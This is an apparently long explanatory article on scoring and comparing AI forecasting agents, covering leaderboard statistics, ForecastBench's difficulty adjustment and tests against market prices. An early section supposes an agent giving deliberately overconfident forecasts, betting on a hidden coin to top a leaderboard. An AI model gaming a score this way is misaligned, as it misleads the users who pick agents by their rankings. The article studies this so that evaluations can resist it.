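Contestants who want to win can also improve their chances by giving forecasts they don't believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and one prize. One forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance, and her rival says 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins whenever the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

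In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a contest with 35 forecasters and ten yes/no questions. Five skilled forecasters changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. These five reached the top five most often. Ten equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, behind even the ten unskilled ones.

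Some contestants choose forecasts to improve their chance of winning. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games by modelling both the games and the other entries, then searching for the forecasts most likely to win a prize. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest also admitted to aiming for the best chance of winning instead of the most accurate answers.

### Betting on a hidden coin

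Overconfidence helps an agent even more when many questions depend on the same event. In the hidden-coin example of Paleka and colleagues, an honest agent that always says 50% loses about half the time to a rival that always says 67%. The full example adds a second rival that always says 33%. The table shows each agent's expected log score per question, where higher is better.

| | Events have a 2/3 chance | Events have a 1/3 chance | Average |
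|---|---|---|---|
| Always 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Always 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest agent has the best average score, but whichever way the coin lands, one of its rivals has a better expected score. With ten questions, the honest agent wins about 14% of the time, when the outcomes split evenly. With 100 questions it wins only about 4% of the time, and with thousands almost never. When a rival wins, a user who picks it gets an agent that should do worse than the honest one on the next test, because the coin is flipped again.

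It is unclear whether today's agents bet like this. Paleka and colleagues doubt that language models are consistent enough to answer hundreds of questions as if one party had already won an election. But an agent can also make such a bet by accident. If a developer tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the best score, that prompt may just have happened to make the model lean towards the right party.

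### Making honest forecasts pay

Paleka and colleagues recommend separate test periods, which make such bets less likely to succeed. If there are four equally long periods, each with its own hidden coin, an agent that bets on one side each time must be right in all four to expect a better total log score than the honest agent. It has a 1 in 16 chance of doing so. Among 100 agents betting independently, about six would still be right in all four, so a comparison of many agents needs more periods.

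Sempere and Lawsen also suggest awarding prizes over larger pools of questions, so that luck and single gambles matter less. In their simulations of numeric questions, forecasters gained much less by distorting one forecast once a contest had more than about ten questions. A larger pool doesn't help if all its questions depend on the same chance event.

Paying forecasters in proportion to a proper score removes the incentive to distort forecasts to win a prize, but many organizers want to award a single large prize. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty the strictly best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance is 50% plus half the amount by which their squared error is lower than the other's.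 The forecaster who believes 80% then has a 50.5% chance of winning if she says so and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%.

But the lottery often gives the prize to the less accurate forecaster. A version with one lottery per question gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, and with enough questions this will almost certainly be the most accurate forecaster. However, honesty is the best strategy in this version only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's view of the others. A lottery also can't remove the incentive to gamble if the fame of coming first is worth more than the prize.

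### Testing many agents at once

Readers of a leaderboard may want to know which agents are better than a reference, such as the base rate. If someone tests 100 agents at the 5% significance level and none is better, about five will still appear better by chance. Even with 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, as with planned checks of a live record. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but misses many agents that are better. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the agents it declares better. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than $0.05 \times k/m$, where $k$ is its position in the list. The method declares that agent better, along with every agent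 that has a smaller p-value.

Here are made-up results for ten agents. The five not shown have p-values above 0.05 and fail every test.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Uncorrected (0.05) | Bonferroni (0.005) | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Better | Better | Better |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Better | Not shown | Better |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Better | Not shown | Better |
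| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Better | Not shown | Better |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | Better | Not shown | Not shown |

Bonferroni suits a company that will announce a single winner and needs to be right, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a developer drawing up a shortlist for further tests who can tolerate a few mistakes. The choice can matter less when the evidence is weak. In *The Copier Line*, for example, Dominus (2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entries, and none beat the market price even under Benjamini-Hochberg.

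A reader who named one agent before seeing any scores can use that agent's ordinary p-value, because the scores didn't influence the choice. The ordinary p-value isn't valid for an agent named afterwards, even if the reason for choosing it is plausible.

### Hidden versions and missing records

These corrections require knowing how many agents were tested, which developers don't always disclose. In early 2025, before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. If 27 versions were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

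To show how much luck can change a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They want the leaderboard's operators to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

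Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so 27 of them offer fewer chances for luck than 27 unrelated models. In the scenarios in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), a lead must be as large to count as statistically supported as it would after 5 to 19 independent tries. Outsiders can't measure how similar the hidden versions are, so Yang and Chen calculate, under different assumptions, how many there could be before a published lead lost its statistical support. On the leaderboard they checked, 391 of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it lacked statistical support even if there were no hidden versions.

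A forecasting service can get the same advantage by shutting down its unsuccessful agents. Suppose it starts 64 agents, each with an even chance of beating the crowd in any quarter, and shuts down any that do worse than the crowd. After a year, about four will have beaten the crowd every quarter. Their records are genuine, but customers can't interpret them without knowing about the other 60.

*Winning by Peeking* describes a forecasting project whose public materials claimed it had beaten the market on 70% of roughly 2,000 predictions. The project's files did not contain the records behind that figure. In the two surviving evaluations, the system beat the market on 7% of 15 events and 38% of 29 events.

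### Choose on one set of questions, report on another

The most dependable safeguard is to choose the agent on one set of questions and report its score on another. Suppose 100 agents all have a true Brier score of 0.180, with a standard error of 0.01 on 400 questions. If the tester uses 200 of those questions to choose, the best agent will score about 0.145 on them. It will average about 0.180 on the other 200, because it was chosen for good luck on the first 200 and is no more likely than the other agents to be lucky again.

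The drawback of splitting is that each half has fewer questions. With 200 questions, the standard error is 0.014, so the 95% interval for the reported score extends 0.028 in each direction. Xu and colleagues used such splits to check their correction, which uses all the tasks. On average across benchmarks, the winner's score on the half used to select it differed from its score on the other half by 2.38 percentage points, and the correction reduced this difference to 0.73 points.

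Developers should split forecasting questions by time, with a gap long enough that no major event affects both sets. A random split could put half of the questions about an election in each set, and an agent that had favored the winning party would do well on both. With a live record, a developer can choose an agent by its score on spring questions, leave it unchanged and report its score on questions asked and resolved in the autumn. The same rule applies when choosing a team of agents, such as the top bots that Metaculus compares with its Pros in FutureEval.

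The second set works only once. If the developer dislikes the autumn score and switches to the runner-up, the autumn questions have been used for selection, and the runner-up must be tested on new questions.

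## Comparing agents that answered different questions

A developer who tests one agent on spring questions and another on autumn questions gets two Brier scores that partly reflect the questions. In this example, agent B has the better score:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Average score of all agents on the same questions | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Difference from the average | −0.05 | +0.02 |

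A did better than its rivals on hard questions, and B did worse than its rivals on easy ones. Subtracting its rivals' average score from each agent's score puts A ahead by 0.07. This adjustment is fair only if both agents had equally good rivals. If weak agents answered A's questions and strong ones answered B's, A could be ahead only because its rivals were weaker.

Scores usually vary far more between questions than between agents. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compares 12 agent configurations on 400 ForecastBench questions, with five runs each. Differences between questions explained 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between configurations explained less than 3%. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) tests seven models and attributes 85.2% of the variation to questions and 0.5% to models. Agents would account for a larger share if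 the comparison included some very weak ones.

The 400 questions came from two ForecastBench rounds. The paper's agent had a Brier Index of 73.3 over both rounds. xAI's Grok 4.20 entered only one round and scored 70.5, while the paper's agent scored 71.9 on that same round. Half of the agent's 2.8-point lead therefore came from questions that Grok never answered, and the remaining 1.4 points were not statistically significant.

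Two agents that share enough questions can be compared on those alone. Otherwise, the scorer has to estimate how hard each agent's questions were.

### Peer and head-to-head scores

The simplest adjustment subtracts the average score on each question from every agent's score, as *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does with the Brier score. Metaculus uses the log score instead. Its peer score is a forecaster's average lead over everyone else who answered the question:

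$$\text{peer score}_i = \frac{100}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\left(\ln p_i - \ln p_j\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasters and $p_i$ is the probability that forecaster $i$ gave to what happened. Suppose three agents forecast an event that then happens:

| Agent | Forecast | Log score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −0.22 | +93 |
| B | 50% | −0.69 | +22 |
| C | 20% | −1.61 | −115 |

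A's log score is 0.47 better than B's and 1.39 better than C's, an average lead of 0.93. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's peer score.

The peer score still depends on who else takes part. Without C, B's score would drop from +22 to −47, even with the same forecast. Peer scores from two tournaments are therefore comparable only if the participants were about equally strong.

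The head-to-head score is the peer score with only two forecasters, or $100 \times \ln(p_A/p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that A and B gave to the outcome that happened. If A gave 80% and B gave 50%, A's score against B is 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or +47. A would average about +10 over many questions by giving 55% to each outcome that happened when B gave 50%. Other entrants can't affect this score, but it can only use questions that both forecasters answered.

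### Why Metaculus adds up the scores

Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores and counts a skipped question as 0. Ranking by average score would reward agents that answered few questions and got lucky. Suppose an agent's peer score on a single question varies by luck with a standard deviation of 60 points. Among 100 agents that are no better than their rivals and answer 30 questions each, about three would average +20 or more. If they answered 300 questions each, almost certainly none would. Metaculus first tried ranking people by average score when it designed its medals for peer accuracy, but moved away from that method.

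Ranking agents by the sum of their scores puts those that answered few questions at a disadvantage. An agent that averages +20 on 30 questions gets 600 points, while one that averages +5 on 300 questions gets 1,500, even if the first is the better forecaster. A tournament rank therefore reflects both skill and participation. To judge accuracy alone, a reader needs the average score per question and its confidence interval.

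The effect on prize money is larger, because each entrant's share is proportional to the square of their total score. Sylvain calculates in *New Tournament Scoring* that someone who joins halfway through gets 25% of the prize they would have earned if they had joined at the start, while someone who misses only the first tenth gets 81%.

The same post explains why Metaculus chose peer scores over its Baseline score, which compares forecasts with chance. If a tournament adds five questions like "Will the sun rise tomorrow?" and everyone answers 99.9%, each entrant's Baseline total rises by about 500 points, but the peer totals stay the same.

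### ForecastBench's two kinds of question

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half, the template-based "dataset questions", draw on five data sources:

- ACLED, which counts armed conflicts, riots and protests
- DBnomics, which supplies temperatures at French weather stations
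- FRED, a collection of US economic statistics
- Yahoo Finance, for share prices
- Wikipedia, for example its lists of world records

In ForecastBench, a dataset question can have up to eight resolution dates, from one week to ten years ahead. The benchmark scores dataset and market questions separately and gives the two groups equal weight. As of August 2026, the superforecasters had 521 resolved dataset questions and 57 resolved market questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a dataset question.

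Question difficulty varies widely between sources. The best agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* had a Brier Index of 90.7 on Manifold questions and 83.0 on Wikipedia questions, but only 49.6 on share prices, about the same as always forecasting 50%. Some ACLED questions ask whether a country will have more than ten times its usual number of conflict events. All 20 such questions in the sample resolved No.

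Bastani and colleagues explain that ForecastBench originally ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores because everyone answered the same questions. This stopped working when newer models joined and answered different questions. GPT-4.5, for example, was released in February 2025 and shares no questions with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024.

### Linking forecasters through shared questions

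For dataset questions, ForecastBench now uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each score as the sum of two effects and some noise:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = a_i + g_j + \text{noise}$$

The forecaster effect $a_i$ is lower for better forecasters, and the question effect $g_j$ is higher for harder questions. (For market questions, the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the market price's own squared error.) The model can compare forecasters who never answered the same question if a third forecaster connects them. In this made-up example, an older model answered both sets of questions:

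| Average Brier score | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older model | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| New agent | – | 0.15 |

The superforecasters' raw score was 0.05 better than the new agent's. But the older model did 0.04 worse on the 2026 questions than on the 2024 questions, so the fixed-effects model estimates that the 2026 questions were 0.04 harder. On the 2024 questions, the new agent would have scored about 0.11, only 0.01 worse than the superforecasters. The same method works for longer chains, where each generation of models links the one before it to the one after.

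With thousands of questions, a computer can fit the effects by alternating between forecasters and questions. It starts with a guess for every forecaster's effect and subtracts it from that forecaster's scores. The average remainder on each question becomes that question's effect. It then uses the question effects to re-estimate the forecaster effects, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

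The data can't determine the overall level of the effects, because adding 0.01 to every forecaster effect and subtracting 0.01 from every question effect leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. This doesn't affect comparisons when chains of shared questions connect all the forecasters, since the gaps between them stay the same. But if no chain connects two groups, shifting the effects for one group and its questions alone also leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so any gap between the groups fits the data equally well.

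### When the links are thin

A chain with few shared questions gives a very uncertain comparison. Suppose paired differences again have a standard deviation of 0.15. The table shows the standard error of the estimated gap between two forecasters:

| Questions shared at each link | Direct comparison | Chain through one other model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.021 | 0.030 |

The gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 was 0.02, too small for a single chain with 50 questions per link to detect reliably. Adding more connecting models helps only partly, because they answer the same questions and tend to make similar mistakes.

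A connecting model can also get worse over time as its knowledge becomes outdated. Suppose this explains half of the older model's 0.04 decline in the example. Then the 2026 questions were only 0.02 harder, and the new agent is 0.03 behind the superforecasters instead of 0.01. Outdated connecting models therefore make new agents look better than they are. Dominus notes that ForecastBench stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. This limits the problem, but comparing forecasters from 2024 and 2026 then requires more connecting models.

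The fixed-effects model also assumes that a hard question worsens everyone's score equally. But on share-price questions, hardly anyone beats a forecast of 50%, so good and bad agents get similar scores. An excellent agent that answered mostly such questions would look ordinary even after the adjustment.

In April 2026, Good Judgment objected that ForecastBench's comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is partly extrapolated, because the two groups answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, conceded in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this extrapolation grows less reliable over time. The institute announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would have humans and current agents answer some of the same questions.

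### Validation and the 50-day wait

ForecastBench's developers tested their adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill they knew. They measured how closely each scoring method's ranking matched the true one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Dominus gives these results from their technical report:

| Scoring method | Rank correlation with true skill |
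|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score (absolute version) | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

In a field of 100 forecasters, a correlation of 0.91 means a forecaster's rank is typically off by about 12 places, compared with about 24 places for a correlation of 0.64. The adjustment is a large improvement, but a lead of a few places is still weak evidence that one forecaster is better than another. The result depends on how closely the simulated forecasters resemble real ones, and the developers tested their own method.

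New models have to wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard. GPT-5, for example, made its first forecasts on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. The developers based the length of the wait on an analysis of how stable the rankings were. According to Dominus, the correlation for market questions levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and roughly 70% of the models in the top quarter after 50 days stay there. The rest drop out, so a model's place in the top quarter after 50 days may still be due to luck.

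A preliminary leaderboard includes an agent once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these early rankings robust. But only forecasts for the first resolution date, one week ahead, can have resolved that early, so the rankings can't measure how well an agent forecasts events months away.

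### Missing forecasts

Skipping hard questions improves a plain Brier average, and difficulty adjustment removes much of that advantage. An agent can still gain by skipping the right questions, depending on how the scorer treats the gaps:

| Treatment of a skipped question | When skipping helps an agent |
|---|---|
| Leave it out of the plain average | The question is harder than the agent's usual ones |
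| Leave it out of the adjusted average | The agent expects a smaller lead over its rivals than usual |
| Count it as a peer score of 0 | The agent expects to do worse than its average rival |
| Fill in a forecast of 50% | The agent's own forecast would do worse than 50% |

ForecastBench counts each unanswered question as a 50% forecast and lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions. A calibrated agent can't expect to gain by skipping a question, because a 50% forecast always has a squared error of 0.25. If the agent believes an event has probability $p$, the expected squared error of its own forecast is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25. Skipping a share-price question with a probability near 50% barely changes the expected error, but skipping an event with a 2% chance raises it from 0.02 to 0.25.

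Suppose an agent has an average squared error of 0.10 on the questions it answers and skips a random 5% of them all. Scoring each skipped question at 0.25 worsens its Brier score by 0.05 × (0.25 − 0.10), or 0.0075. That is nearly half of the superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the best models in early 2026, and the agent would still meet the 95% rule.

Filling in missing forecasts can also make an agent that fails less often look like a better forecaster. In early experiments for *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the model Kimi K2.5 seemed to improve greatly when it kept structured notes on the evidence. But it submitted forecasts for 82.4% of market questions with the notes and only 6.2% without them, and the scorer counted each failed run as a forecast of 50%. The paper leaves these results out for that reason. A record should give the share of questions answered and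 the accuracy on those questions separately, because a developer can often fix crashes without improving the agent's judgment.

### Forecasts made at different times

Two forecasts of the same event can also differ in difficulty, because later forecasters have seen more news. Suppose the event happens, and two agents had forecast it at different times:

| | Two months before | One day before |
|---|---|---|
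| Agent's forecast | 60% | 90% |
| Crowd's forecast at that time | 40% | 95% |
| Agent's squared error | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Difference from the crowd's squared error | −0.20 | +0.0075 |

The late forecast has the better raw score, but the early one added far more to what the crowd knew. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for human forecasters by subtracting a baseline from each forecast's score. The baseline is the score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts, each from a different person.

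Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, so each forecast counts for as long as it stands. In one of its examples, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. A good forecast on the first day would have raised the average.

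Questions that can resolve early need an extra rule. Suppose a question is open for two days, and the event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first day and can't happen on the second. If scoring stops when the event happens, the first day's forecast makes up the whole score after a Yes but only half of it after a No. The forecaster would then get the best expected score by forecasting 33% on the first day instead of 20%. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the remaining days as 0 and still dividing by the full length of the question, so the first day's forecast has the same weight whether or not the event happens.

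Calibration is also harder to study when forecasts change. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that Brier score decompositions such as Murphy's don't readily apply to tournaments where people update their forecasts or some forecasts count more than others.

Testers can avoid most of these problems by having every agent forecast at the same moment. ForecastBench sets one due date for each round. Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which count only the forecast in place at a chosen time. Neither method rewards an agent for updating quickly when news arrives, so a user who needs that ability has to test it separately.

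### Why a published score can change on its own

On 9 April 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier Index of 80.3 on ForecastBench's market questions. By 10 August it had dropped to 75.6, although they hadn't made a new forecast since July 2024.

Dominus traced the drop to the way ForecastBench converts adjusted scores into the index. It first subtracts each question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error. On average, this gives the superforecasters −0.0173, and that number stayed essentially the same. ForecastBench then adds back $C$, the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score:

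$$\text{index} = \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{adjusted score} + C}\right) \times 100$$

As more questions resolved, $C$ rose from about 0.056 to 0.077:

| | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty $C$ | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

Gaps between forecasters change too, because of the square root. A forecaster exactly as accurate as the market price on the due date has an adjusted score of 0. The superforecasters' lead over such a forecaster shrank from 4.0 index points to 3.3, even though no one's accuracy changed.

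Comparing index values from different dates can reverse a ranking. In August, the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, had a market index of 76.6. That looks 3.7 points worse than the superforecasters' April figure, but on the August leaderboard the system was 1 point ahead of them. Taking both scores from the same day's leaderboard, or comparing the adjusted scores before $C$ is added, avoids this problem.

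Until 4 March 2026, the same leaderboard columns held Brier scores. The column names didn't change when the index replaced those scores, so older copies of the leaderboard need particular care.

Metaculus's FutureEval leaderboard instead uses a fixed reference model. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that the leaderboard sets GPT-4o's skill to 0, so a model's score is its skill relative to GPT-4o's and doesn't depend directly on how hard the latest questions were.

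## Testing whether an agent improves on the market price

An agent can get an excellent Brier score on prediction-market questions by repeating the market price, because the price already reflects the research of many traders. Such a score measures the market's accuracy rather than the agent's skill. Someone who can look up the price for free needs to know whether the agent improves on it.

### Copied prices

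Models on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard receive a market price in the prompt for each market question. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was the best language model on these questions, even though several newer models had joined the leaderboard since its release. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

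Those prices were typically ten days old by the forecast deadline, so a model that looked up the latest price and copied it would probably have done better.

An agent that can search the web can find the market price and copy it even if the prompt leaves it out. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions. In its explanation of one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in pointing this out. *AIA Forecaster* blocked its agent from the largest prediction markets' websites to keep it from finding prices.

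An agent's forecasts can correlate highly with the market price even if the agent didn't copy it, because well-informed forecasters often agree. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A good forecaster who never saw the price would often come close to it on such questions.

### The market-relative score

The basic test subtracts the agent's squared error from the market's on each question:

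$$d_i = (m_i - y_i)^2 - (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $m_i$ is the market price, $p_i$ is the agent's forecast and $y_i$ is the outcome. A positive average means that the agent was more accurate than the market. In this made-up example, the average is +0.025:

| Outcome | Market price | Agent's forecast | Market's squared error | Agent's squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 75% | 0.1600 | 0.0625 | +0.0975 |
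| No | 20% | 25% | 0.0400 | 0.0625 | −0.0225 |
| Yes | 97% | 97% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0 |

An agent that copies the price gets zero on every question. The score is a paired difference, so the formulas for comparing two agents also give its interval. If the whole interval is above zero, the record is evidence that the agent improves on the price.

Small improvements take many questions to detect. Suppose the market price is 60% on every question and the agent correctly forecasts 65%. The agent's Brier score would be better by 0.0025 on average, and a test would need about 2,850 independent questions to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

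The result also depends on the date of the market price. On 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, Dominus calculated a Brier score of 0.0767 for prices on the forecast deadline and 0.0843 for the prices in the prompts, which were ten days older. An agent that copied the newer price would therefore have a Brier score 0.0076 lower than the older price's, without any forecasting skill.

ForecastBench measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the deadline price. Its adjusted score is therefore the same test with the sign reversed, and copying the deadline price scores exactly zero. That zero corresponded to 72.3 on the Brier Index in August 2026. Copying the older price from the prompt would have scored about 70.9, which Dominus calls the "copier line". Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 were at or below that line.

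Readers can easily miss that a top-ranked agent is less accurate than the market price, because scoring agents relative to the market doesn't change their ranking if they all answered the same questions. The market's error on each question is the same for every agent. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by developers of forecasting systems, gives an example from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. The market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 model configurations. GPT-4o had the best score of any model, 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 configurations had the price in their prompts. GPT-4o would also rank first by market-relative score, although its user would have done better to use the market price.

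### 527 entries against the price

In a forum post from August 2026, Dominus applied this test to ForecastBench's public data, which held 423,396 resolved market-question forecasts from 33 rounds. The test covered the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus used a bootstrap with 2,000 draws to get a 95% interval for its average difference from the deadline price.

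After a correction that controls the false discovery rate, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Two came close:

| | Lead over the deadline price | 95% interval | Uncorrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

Both intervals are entirely above zero, but luck could explain this. About 90 entries weren't clearly worse than the price, and if all of them were exactly as accurate as the price, about two would still have intervals entirely above zero.

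Dominus considers the uncorrected p-values fair because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human comparison group from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system in July because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, so the winner's curse may have inflated its lead. The superforecasters' result is limited by its sample of 57 questions from a single day in July 2024. The intervals for both may also be too narrow, because drawing questions one at a time treats them as independent.

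Dominus describes 442 entries as doing worse than the price they were shown, but some of them may have been as accurate as that price. The test compared them with the deadline price, which was ten days newer. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would trail the deadline price by about 0.0076, enough to count as significantly worse if it answered thousands of questions.

ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Across 30 such comparisons, showing the price improved the Brier Index by a median of about 16 points:

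| | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |

The typical model barely beat a constant forecast of 50% when it wasn't given the market price. It did worse than the price even when it was given it, so its changes to the price made the forecasts worse on average.

Dominus lists several caveats. The comparison with and without prices covers only ForecastBench's own models. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so readers can't tell how an agent arrived at a forecast close to the price. The copier line assumes a representative mix of questions and moves as more questions resolve. The 2,000 random draws are too few to apply the stricter Bonferroni correction.

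An agent could also score better relative to the market by answering more questions priced near 50%. The average entry did better relative to the market on these questions than on those priced near 0% or 100%, by 0.035, which is twice the superforecasters' lead. The difference was only 0.013 among the strongest entries, of which there were about 90, and adjusting for the mix of questions barely changed the superforecasters' result.

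### Does the forecast add information?

An agent that is less accurate than the market can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. In this example, both events happen, and a user combines three parts market price with one part agent:

| | Market price | Agent | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Second event | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.185 | 0.125 |

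The agent loses to the market, but the combination beats both. To find out whether this holds over a whole record, a scorer can fit the weights to resolved questions and test the combination on questions left out of the fit. The developers of *AIA Forecaster* did this on two sets of questions:

| | Agent's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Weight on the agent (95% interval) | Combination's Brier score |
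|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) | 0.106 |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) | 0.079 |

On the heavily traded markets, the agent was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two forecasts was more accurate than using the price alone. On ForecastBench, the agent alone was more accurate than the price. Both tests were backtests, so if information from after the forecast date leaked to the agent, the results would look the same as if the agent had used information the market lacked. In a live test, the agent scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed, too few to show which was more accurate.

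Economists often use a regression instead, which predicts the outcome from the price and the forecast together:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{m}{1-m} + c\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $q$ is the predicted probability of a Yes, $m$ is the price and $p$ is the agent's forecast. If $c$ is zero, the forecast adds no information beyond the price. If $c$ is positive, the forecast helps predict the outcome even when the price is known.

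The estimate of $c$ is unstable when the agent's forecasts stay close to the price, because the regression can't reliably separate their contributions. Vaticinus Research split the questions in each of 25 ForecastBench rounds into random halves and ranked the models by $c$ on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score, so a leaderboard based on $c$ would mostly reflect noise.

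For whole groups of forecasters, Vaticinus Research used a steadier measure, which is how much the log score improves when the forecast is added to a regression that already includes the price. Even a worthless forecast appears to improve the score by $1/(2N)$ on average over $N$ questions, because the regression fits some of the noise. After subtracting this amount, Vaticinus Research reports an average gain of 0.0012 for language models and 0.091 for superforecasters. If the price gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, a gain of 0.0012 would raise that to 70.1%, and a gain of 0.091 to 76.7%. The models' gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026.

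The contrast with humans is less certain than it looks from these numbers. The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters in a single round. The preprint also seems to use the market price from ten days before the deadline, so the superforecasters could use news from after that date, which many of the models never saw. Its superforecaster median beat the market by 0.044, while Dominus found a lead of only 0.017 over the deadline price on nearly the same questions. Part of the humans' gain may also come from correcting systematic errors in the price, which requires no new information about the events.

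The result for models comes mainly from plain models with fixed prompts, some of which received news articles. Systems from outside teams, many of which did their own research, had a higher average gain of 0.0040, but this fell to almost zero without their best round. The preprint therefore doesn't rule out that an agent with good search can add information, as *AIA Forecaster* appeared to do.

### What trading profits show

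Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and the event's true chance is 63%. An agent that forecasts 75% would buy the share and make 3 cents on average before trading costs. But its expected Brier score is worse than the market's, because 75% is further from 63% than 60% is. To make money, an agent only has to be right about whether the price is too high or too low. Profit is therefore closer to the regression's test of added information than to the market-relative score.

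A profit from real trades also shows that someone could have acted on the forecasts at available prices, which no accuracy score can show. But profit depends on several things besides forecasting.

**Stake sizes.** If the agent in the example trusts its 75% and sizes its bets to make its money grow fastest, it will stake 37.5% of its funds each time. If the true chance is 63%, its funds will shrink by about 3.3% per bet over many such bets, even though every bet has a positive expected profit. Staking 7.5%, the right amount for that chance, would make them grow by about 0.2% per bet. Large stakes can also make a lucky agent look skilled, since one big win can outweigh a hundred small losses.

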